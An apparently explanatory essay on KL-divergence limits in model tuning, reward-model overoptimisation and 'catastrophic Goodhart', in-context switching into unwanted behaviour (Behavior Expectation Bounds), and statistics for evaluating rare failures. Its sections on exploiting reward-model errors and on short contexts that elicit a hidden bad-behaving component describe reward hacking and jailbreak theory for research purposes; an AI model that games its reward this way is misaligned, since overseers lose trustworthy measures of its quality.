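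The guarantee is useful only if the reference is safe enough. If the reference causes a disaster once in 1,000 actions, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause one in 100. The limit on how many times likelier an output can become also applies to each selection separately. A program that picks the best of 16 continuations after every sentence could make a particular ten-sentence answer 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. The limit doesn't necessarily hold for a model trained to imitate best-of-16 answers, because the imitation can be inaccurate on the rare outputs that matter.

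Limiting KL divergence also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that optimising less strongly would restrict all of an agent's planning, and does not expect the safety benefit to justify that loss.

### When more reward makes answers worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers using its "gold" scores, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

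The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the divergence at its peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

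Two of their findings weaken the case for relying on a KL limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same number of nats can correspond to different gold scores under different methods. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the divergence reached in training. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping and did not improve the trade-off between gold score and divergence, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

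*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact form of the curve remains uncertain.

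The square root has a simple explanation if the reference's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The identity for the penalised objective implies that, for every β, the average reward is at most β × D(P‖Q) + β ln Z. For normal rewards measured from their average, β ln Z is σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that gives the lowest bound yields, for a divergence of K,

gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

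At 1.84 nats the bound is 1.92σ, and best-of-16 achieves about 1.77σ.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt. The true gain is then at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

so beyond a certain point extra divergence cannot buy any more true reward. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that point is at 6.4 nats, and doubling the data moves it by only about 0.7. They tested the idea with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

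This is a good fit, but the theory assumes that every answer's reward is independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalise to new answers. The bound also only limits what the best method could achieve, so a worse method could still make answers steadily worse.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The σ√(2K) bound needs Z to be finite, but Z is infinite for heavy-tailed rewards, however large β is. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−st) with s > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such rewards, a model can reach any average reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

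The construction takes all answers with a reward above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Because each of these answers has a reward of at least t, together they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

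Before tuning, the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t might be 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, or e^(−t), which is a light one. If tuning raises that probability to 1/t in both cases, the average reward rises by about 1.3 to 1.5 for the heavy tail and by about 1 for the light one.

| Threshold t | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
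| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

Suppose the proxy reward is an answer's true value plus an error. If the true value is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, a model can use this method to reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its average true value is no higher than the reference's. The model behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely writes something that the reward model scores far above its true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

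The argument shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the easiest way to gain reward may then be to make the rare errors more extreme and let ordinary quality fall.

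They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. One 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for overrated texts found nothing useful for the recipe. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models they examined are old and small by 2026 standards. Aouad and colleagues got a close fit from a theory that assumes normally distributed rewards, which is some further evidence for light tails.

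A developer could rule the problem out by capping the reward scores. Capping is riskier when the true stakes are also heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

A density-ratio limit also blocks the recipe. At t = 1,000, the heavy-tailed example makes the overrated answers a million times as likely, while best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. But a density-ratio limit doesn't guarantee any improvement. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that accepts only answers above a reward threshold, like a quantilizer with a very small top share. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted answers returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because their high scores come from error.

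Light-tailed error alone does not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper bound, and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, then the true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. In practice, the error probably does depend on the true value. Suppose the reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate, and strong optimisation selects those. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models appear light-tailed.

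### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

Developers also hope that staying close to the reference preserves what the model could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provided the clearest support in *RL's Razor*. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models tuned by reinforcement learning lost much less of their performance on other benchmarks, even without a KL penalty.

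The best predictor of forgetting was D(Q‖P), the divergence of the reference from the tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. The KL penalty uses the opposite direction, D(P‖Q). D(Q‖P) is large when the tuned model has stopped giving answers that the reference gave. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, D(Q‖P) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for D(P‖Q), 80% for TV, and between 34% and 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. For the language models, D(Q‖P) explained 71%.

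Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the correlation by experiment. Many labellings are equally correct in the toy task, so they calculated the one closest to the original model and used it for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of target answers matters more than the training method.

They argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the reference because it reweights the model's own answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem 25% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers makes each of them four times as likely. This gives a divergence D(P‖Q) of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Imitating someone else's solutions can require a much larger divergence. The theorem concerns D(P‖Q), so it doesn't directly explain why D(Q‖P) predicts forgetting best.

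Other groups found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and data sets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports eight correlations, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54, for models trained on news-style and biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only about six tuned models, too few to distinguish any of the eight from zero. These results don't support the claim, but they are only weak evidence against it.

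A small KL divergence on the new task's prompts does not guarantee a small divergence on other prompts. A model could match its reference on every chemistry question and still differ on every legal one. Guaranteeing performance on an old task requires limiting the divergence on that task's prompts. If scores on that task run from 0 to 1, the average score can fall by at most the total variation distance (TV), which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats per answer therefore allows a fall of at most 0.1. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound in terms of KL per token, and concludes that a KL penalty on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

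The experiments with explicit penalties fit that conclusion. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the news passages, its mathematics score fell from 37% to 24% without a penalty and only to 36% with one. On the biomedical documents, the same model did slightly worse with the penalty than without it. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing the penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference.

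Training on a model's own answers isn't always enough to prevent forgetting either. For models that control robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding forgetting also required a large pretrained model and a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities. This difference may explain some of the forgetting that output divergence doesn't capture.

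### Side effects of activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training, by adding a vector to its internal activations as it generates text. Some vectors, for example, tend to make answers more honest. Steering also changes the model's output distribution, so KL divergence from the unsteered model seems a natural measure of how much has changed besides the intended behaviour.

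A per-token average can hide where the change occurs. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that the divergence was largest in the first few tokens of an answer and then quickly levelled off. Those tokens often determine what kind of answer follows, so changing them can affect everything after them.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a related measure, the average surprisal of steered text under the unsteered model. This equals the steered text's entropy plus the KL divergence, both per token, so if steering makes the text more predictable, the fall in entropy can hide a rise in divergence. Suppose the unsteered model's text has an entropy of 1 nat per token, and steering makes the model repeat one stock answer whose surprisal is also 1 nat per token. The entropy falls to 0 and the divergence rises from 0 to 1, so the measure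 stays at 1. The paper also tracks answer length, which matters because strong steering towards compassion with one method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

Even an exact KL divergence would give only the total change, and a developer usually wants to know which behaviours changed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured this by steering each of 67 behaviours in three models and recording the effect on the others. Similarity between the behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. The paper instead proposes a method that ranks the likely side effects of a steering vector and predicts whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker.

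## How much context does it take to change how a model behaves?

A few sentences of context can be enough to move a model from one way of writing to another, even one it would almost never start with. The number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare the second way is at the start, so making it a thousand times rarer may add just one or two. This assumes the model acts like a mixture of distinct ways of writing, which researchers have tested only in part.

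### Context as evidence

Suppose a model writes each text either informally throughout, with probability α, or formally throughout, with probability 1 − α. If A is the distribution of its informal texts and B that of its formal ones, the model's distribution over whole texts is αA + (1 − α)B. Once the context contains some text s, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the continuation comes from A:

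odds of A after s = α/(1 − α) × A(s)/B(s)

The new log odds are the starting log odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the text s. An observer would compute the same sum to decide which of two sources wrote s, but here the result also determines what the model writes next.

Let β be the KL divergence of A from B per sentence, which is the average evidence for A in one informal sentence. (It is unrelated to the penalty strength β in the previous section.) If α is small, the log odds after n informal sentences average about nβ − ln(1/α). The two components have equal weight when this is zero, which gives the switching length:

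n = ln(1/α)/β

With α = 0.001 and β = 2, the switching length is about 3.5 sentences. The table assumes that every informal sentence supplies exactly 2 nats.

| Informal sentences read | Log odds of A | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −4.9 | 0.007 |
| 2 | −2.9 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 4 | +1.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | +3.1 | 0.96 |

The log odds rise steadily, but the weight hardly changes at first and then jumps from 0.29 to 0.75 with a single sentence. If the informal component were ten times rarer at the start, the switch would come only 1.15 sentences later. Each formal sentence in the context lowers the log odds by D(B‖A) on average.

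### Learning a task from examples

This account of context began as an explanation of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

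In their theory, the source of each training document first draws a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography. It then produces the text with a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. When its prompt lists people with their nationalities, it can infer in the same way that a nationality should follow the next name.

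The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. In a biography, a nationality might lead on to an occupation, but in the prompt it leads to another person's name. Each such jump is improbable under every concept and can count as evidence for the wrong one. Xie and colleagues therefore require the right concept, θ\*, to be distinguishable from every other concept θ:

sum over an example's k tokens of KL(θ\*‖θ) > error at the start + error at the separator

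Each term on the left is the average KL divergence between the two concepts' predictions for one token. The two errors cap the misleading evidence that one example can add. If the condition holds, the most likely prediction under the training distribution becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows without limit.

Suppose each token supplies 0.5 nats and the errors add up to 4 nats per example. Examples must then be longer than eight tokens. A ten-token example supplies at least 1 nat on balance, but with six-token examples the guarantee fails however many the prompt contains. Concepts that fail the condition must still be close to the right one in KL divergence, so their predictions are similar. Xie and colleagues show that the extra error in this case shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to example length.

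"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on small models trained on about 10 million artificial tokens from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

Two results don't follow from the theory. First, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text, but their accuracies were 81% and 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% with a slightly worse loss of 1.35. Second, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas a simple sum of log-likelihood ratios would be the same in any order.

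The proof also assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the training data include the right concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### Behavior Expectation Bounds

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to ask whether training can make an unwanted behaviour unreachable. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might write next, weighted by their probability.

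They split the model into a badly behaved component A, with weight α, and the rest, B. A's average score must be at most γ, a negative number, after every possible context. A must also be β-distinguishable from B, meaning that after texts of any length drawn from A, the KL divergence between the two components' distributions for the next sentence averages more than β.

The main theorem is that some text with a length of

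(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β

sentences brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, where ε is as small as one likes. With α = e^(−20), β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the length is (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/5, or about 5.2 sentences. The first four give the component equal weight, and the rest make it dominate. The starting weight in this example is about two in a billion.

The proof first uses the chain rule to show that the log-likelihood ratio of n sentences from A averages more than nβ, so at least one such text has a ratio above nβ. After that text, the weight of B is at most e^(−nβ)/α, or 0.0025 in the example. The model's distribution for the next sentence is then within 0.0025 of A's in TV. Since scores span 2, the average scores differ by at most 0.005, which is within the permitted 0.01.

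Several common safeguards increase the length of text needed to change the model's behaviour, but a long enough text can still change it. Best-of-n sampling adds ln n to the numerator, which adds about half a sentence in the example when n = 16. An opening text that favours good behaviour raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for B, so outweighing them takes more text from the other side.

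Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2, a 2023 model family that is now several generations old. The component's starting weight was tiny, but each sentence supplied several nats or more, so the implied switching length was a few sentences.

### Does the difference between the components last?

Calling a model a mixture assumes almost nothing, because one can split any distribution into components. For example, suppose a model makes each sentence formal or informal by a separate fair coin flip. We can split its distribution into two equally weighted components, texts that begin informally and texts that begin formally. The first sentence identifies the component with certainty, but the two components are identical from the second sentence on, so β is zero. The model's next sentence is informal half the time, however many informal sentences are in its context.

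The theorem excludes this split by requiring β to stay positive as the context grows and A to keep its behaviour after every context. The argument depends on both conditions, and a real model is not guaranteed to have a component that meets them.

Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence can shrink, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. The table uses the same starting weight and ε as before, but the evidence in the nth sentence falls at different rates.

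| Evidence from the nth sentence, in nats | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 5/√n | 11 |
| 5/n | 102 |
| 5/n² | No number is enough |

In the last row, the total evidence never exceeds 8.2 nats, but equal weights require 20 nats. The components' predictions also become nearly identical, so a behaviour that lasts in A would also have to appear in B.

The experiments only partly test these conditions. Nobody knows how to extract a component from a language model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted models fine-tuned to show a behaviour. They argue that a substitute should resemble a true component if the original training data included similar text. In one experiment, the divergence between a substitute and the ordinary chat model stayed well above zero as the context grew, but two separate models can differ permanently without either being a component of the other.

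In a second experiment, the chat model's predictions moved towards the stand-in's as the context grew, and the divergence between them fell towards zero. The mixture theory predicts this convergence, but so does any other account in which a model imitates the style of its context. The result therefore can't show that the model contains fixed components with fixed starting weights.

### A text that exists and a text that someone writes

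The theorem guarantees that a suitable text exists. Most sufficiently long texts from the component are also suitable if the variance of the evidence meets a further condition. Neither result gives the probability that ordinary use produces such a text.

That chance is easy to bound when the model writes the context itself. If it writes a long text with no prompt, the weight of A goes up and down, but its expected value stays at α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the weight ever reaches 1/2 is at most 2α, or about four in a billion when α is e^(−20). A model that starts out well behaved is therefore very unlikely to drift into A on its own.

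However, people don't write like the model, and their texts may be far more probable under A than the model's own texts are. Someone who normally writes informally could accidentally switch the model in the first example within four sentences. How often people trigger an unwanted behaviour this way depends on the prompt distribution, which the theorem doesn't account for. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a bad sentence doesn't necessarily lead to a bad answer.

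### Small weights and zero weights

No context can raise a component's weight from zero, but context can increase any positive weight, however small. The theory therefore distinguishes sharply between removing a behaviour and making it rare, but samples can't show which has happened. Without helpful context, an observer would need about 2.2 billion answers to have a 99% chance of seeing a component with a weight of e^(−20) even once.

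Exact zeros are also unlikely, since neither softmax nor the optimum under a KL penalty creates them. In practice, it matters more whether the weight is large enough to recover within the model's context window. If each sentence supplies 5 nats and the window holds 100 sentences, a weight far below e^(−500) is effectively zero.

Training may change β as well as α. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a chat model as in the same model before chat training. They conjectured that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. Suppose α falls from e^(−4) to e^(−20) while β rises from 1 to 5. The component starts out about 9 million times rarer, but the switching length is four sentences in both cases.

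### Fitting the theory to learning curves

Researchers have since fitted Bayesian formulas directly to the way models respond to examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for the probability that a model gives to the next correct example after n others. With two possible tasks, A and B, it is

(ρ₁p₁ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₂p₂ⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ₁p₁ⁿ + ρ₂p₂ⁿ)

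Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the tasks' starting weights, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities each task gives to a correct example. If A has a starting weight of 1% and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the curve rises from 0.11 with no examples to 0.17 after one, 0.46 after two, 0.80 after three and 0.89 after four. Arora and colleagues also multiply n by a fitted constant, because some examples are more informative than others.

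They compared this Bayesian curve with three others on small models trained on the kind of artificial data that Xie and colleagues introduced. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error, 0.049 relative to the average value, against 0.062 for the best of the others. When they fitted the curves to all the points, all four had errors between 0.027 and 0.028. A close fit to a complete learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing Bayesian inference.

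The fitted constants suggest a different effect of training than the conjecture about β does. Arora and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with and without instruction tuning, and concluded that the tuning lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model picked it up from context. In that case β stays the same, and the switching length grows with ln(1/α). Under both accounts, reducing the starting weight alone adds little to the switching length.

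### Adding steering to context

Activation steering fits into the same sum. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes a concept's starting weight, while examples supply evidence for it. Their formula for the log odds of the concept is

b + a × m + γ × N^(1−d)

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering vector and N is the number of examples. The constants a, γ and d come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. Earlier, γ stood for a behaviour score.

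The formula predicts that the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as N^(1−d) increases, and another as the steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two effects add up in the log odds, so steering changes the number of examples needed for the behaviour to reach a probability of 50%. If b is −6, γ is 1 and d is 0.5, that number is 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

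Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using yes-or-no questions about five personas and up to 128 examples. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and its predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. These correlations are strong, but the formula's constants were fitted to the same personas, so the results don't show that it could predict the switching point for a new persona.

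The exponent departs from the simplest Bayesian account, in which independent examples supply equal evidence on average. With d = 0.5, a hundred examples count for only ten times as much as one, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth of what the first did. Bigelow and colleagues introduced this discount because earlier studies had found power laws in learning curves. As in the second row of the table above, the evidence still grows without limit, but a switch takes longer.

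The account also failed in places. Very strong steering no longer had a steady effect on the log odds, and steering had no clear effect at all in Phi-4-mini, another small model. Steering usually worked in only one or a few of a model's layers. The formula fitted averages over many questions better than the raw data, so a switching point that is accurate for the average may still be wrong for a particular prompt. The experiments covered only choices between a concept and its absence.

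### Do models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

A stricter test uses data whose order carries no information, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. After seeing ten flips, a Bayesian should give heads the same probability on the next flip as on the fiftieth flip from now, because it has no further data yet. This is an example of the martingale property. If a model generates more flips itself and its average prediction drifts, it is not predicting as a Bayesian would.

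Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2024. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that they found consistent drift in GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, especially on longer sequences. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts their conclusion that language models are not Bayesian in general. The drift is a problem for anyone who extrapolates exact Bayesian weights to long contexts. It doesn't refute every mixture account, because the order of sentences matters in ordinary text, and predictions for later sentences can properly differ from those for the next one.

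*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to a model's reasoning. A Bayesian's belief should not change on average, whatever its starting value, because it should already account for any predictable change. The score measures how well the starting belief predicts the change. If a model usually ends higher when it starts at 70% and lower when it starts at 30%, reasoning is entrenching its initial opinions.

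Other tests found closer agreement with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities on new evidence more consistently with the theorem. None of the models had instruction tuning, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes 2026 experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra showing that small transformers can come close to the exact Bayesian answer in controlled tasks where researchers can calculate it. Whether a transformer learns to do this depends on its training environment, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*.

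## What can a finite set of tests show about a model in use?

A model that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. That limit on the failure rate holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Real prompts usually differ from test prompts, and recent models can often distinguish the two.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts, and an evaluator draws n prompts independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

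p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. For n = 3,000, this limit is 0.1%, and the 99% limit, 4.6/n, is about 0.15%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that it can make side effects look more common than they are. The limit is the highest rate that fits the data, so the true rate may be far lower. Bringing the limit down to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in a million.

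*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. A count of zero failures from a program that grades a model's answers needs the same check. If the program misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt. The evaluator then has only 300 independent tests, and the limit is 1%.

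### Forecasting failures that the tests did not find

The rule of three uses only whether each answer was a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. That probability can be tiny without being zero. Let q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the worst of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that in many cases

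−ln q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend the curve to larger n.

For example, suppose q(100) is e^(−20), or two in a billion, and q(1,000) is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent, so the forecast is e^(−5), or 0.7%, for 10,000 prompts and e^(−2.5), or 8%, for 100,000. An evaluator who drew one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

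To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then computed the probability that two Claude models from 2024, and their base versions, would give one specific harmful answer to each prompt. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. Only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. A smaller experiment used full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku to forecast whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time, and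 these forecasts were right in 75% of cases.

These results are encouraging for a forecast over two orders of magnitude, but the method doesn't give the kind of guarantee that the rule of three does. If one in 50,000 real prompts is of a dangerous kind that the test set happens to lack, the ten highest probabilities may not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but note that people who want harmful answers may change their prompts in response to the model.

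### Error bars on a benchmark score

Most tests produce an average score, which has random error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, that is 1.3 percentage points. If two models each score 80% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +3.5 points.

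Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the interval for the difference between their scores, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. When the scores are equal, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that exactly one model gets right. If d is 10%, the interval shrinks to about ±2 points.

Equal scores do not show that two models are equal, even when the confidence interval is narrow. Two models that each miss 200 of 1,000 questions might miss the same ones, or they might miss entirely different ones, such as medical questions for one and legal questions for the other, and disagree on 400. A score summarizes the answers, so by the data processing inequality it can lose differences that are present in the full answers.

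Questions often come in related groups, and standard errors that treat them as independent are then too small. If each group has g questions and two scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (g − 1)ρ times what it would be if the scores were independent. Miller calculated the correct standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence, so the questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H.

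Drawing K answers to each question removes part of the noise:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question/K)/n

Suppose the probability of a right answer is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the score's total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, and the rest can be reduced only by adding questions. Treating answers to the same question as separate questions would make the score look more precise than it is.

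Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the output distribution being tested. On a true-or-false test where the probability of a right answer at temperature 1 varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

### Showing that two scores are close

A test may find no significant difference because it had too little data. Suppose one model is 3 percentage points more accurate than another, and on 10% of questions one is right and the other wrong. With 200 shared questions and a type I error rate of 5%, the power is about 27%, so nearly three in four such comparisons would miss the gap. Under somewhat noisier assumptions, Miller's sample-size formula gives 969 questions for 80% power to detect a 3-point gap.

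The same caution applies to tests of whole answers, such as Model Equality Testing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare answers by how similar their meanings are in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, and write that the output distributions may still differ when their test finds no change.

Equivalence testing treats two models as different unless the data show that they are close. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −δ or less, and declares equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

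In the example of two models that tie on 1,000 shared questions with a standard error of 1 point, the 90% interval for their difference is ±1.6 points. The models therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points but fail with a margin of 1. If the models are equal, the test needs about 8,600 questions to give them an 80% chance of passing with the 1-point margin.

Small experiments can have almost no chance of passing an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examine a comparison of two training methods with two training runs each. The average AUROCs differed by no more than 0.006, but the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. They calculate that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80%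 chance would have required 12 runs per method. A larger test set could not have replaced the extra runs, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

In very large experiments, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials. It therefore reports the smallest margin at which its results would pass an equivalence test, calculated as the size of the estimated effect plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can decide whether that margin is small enough.

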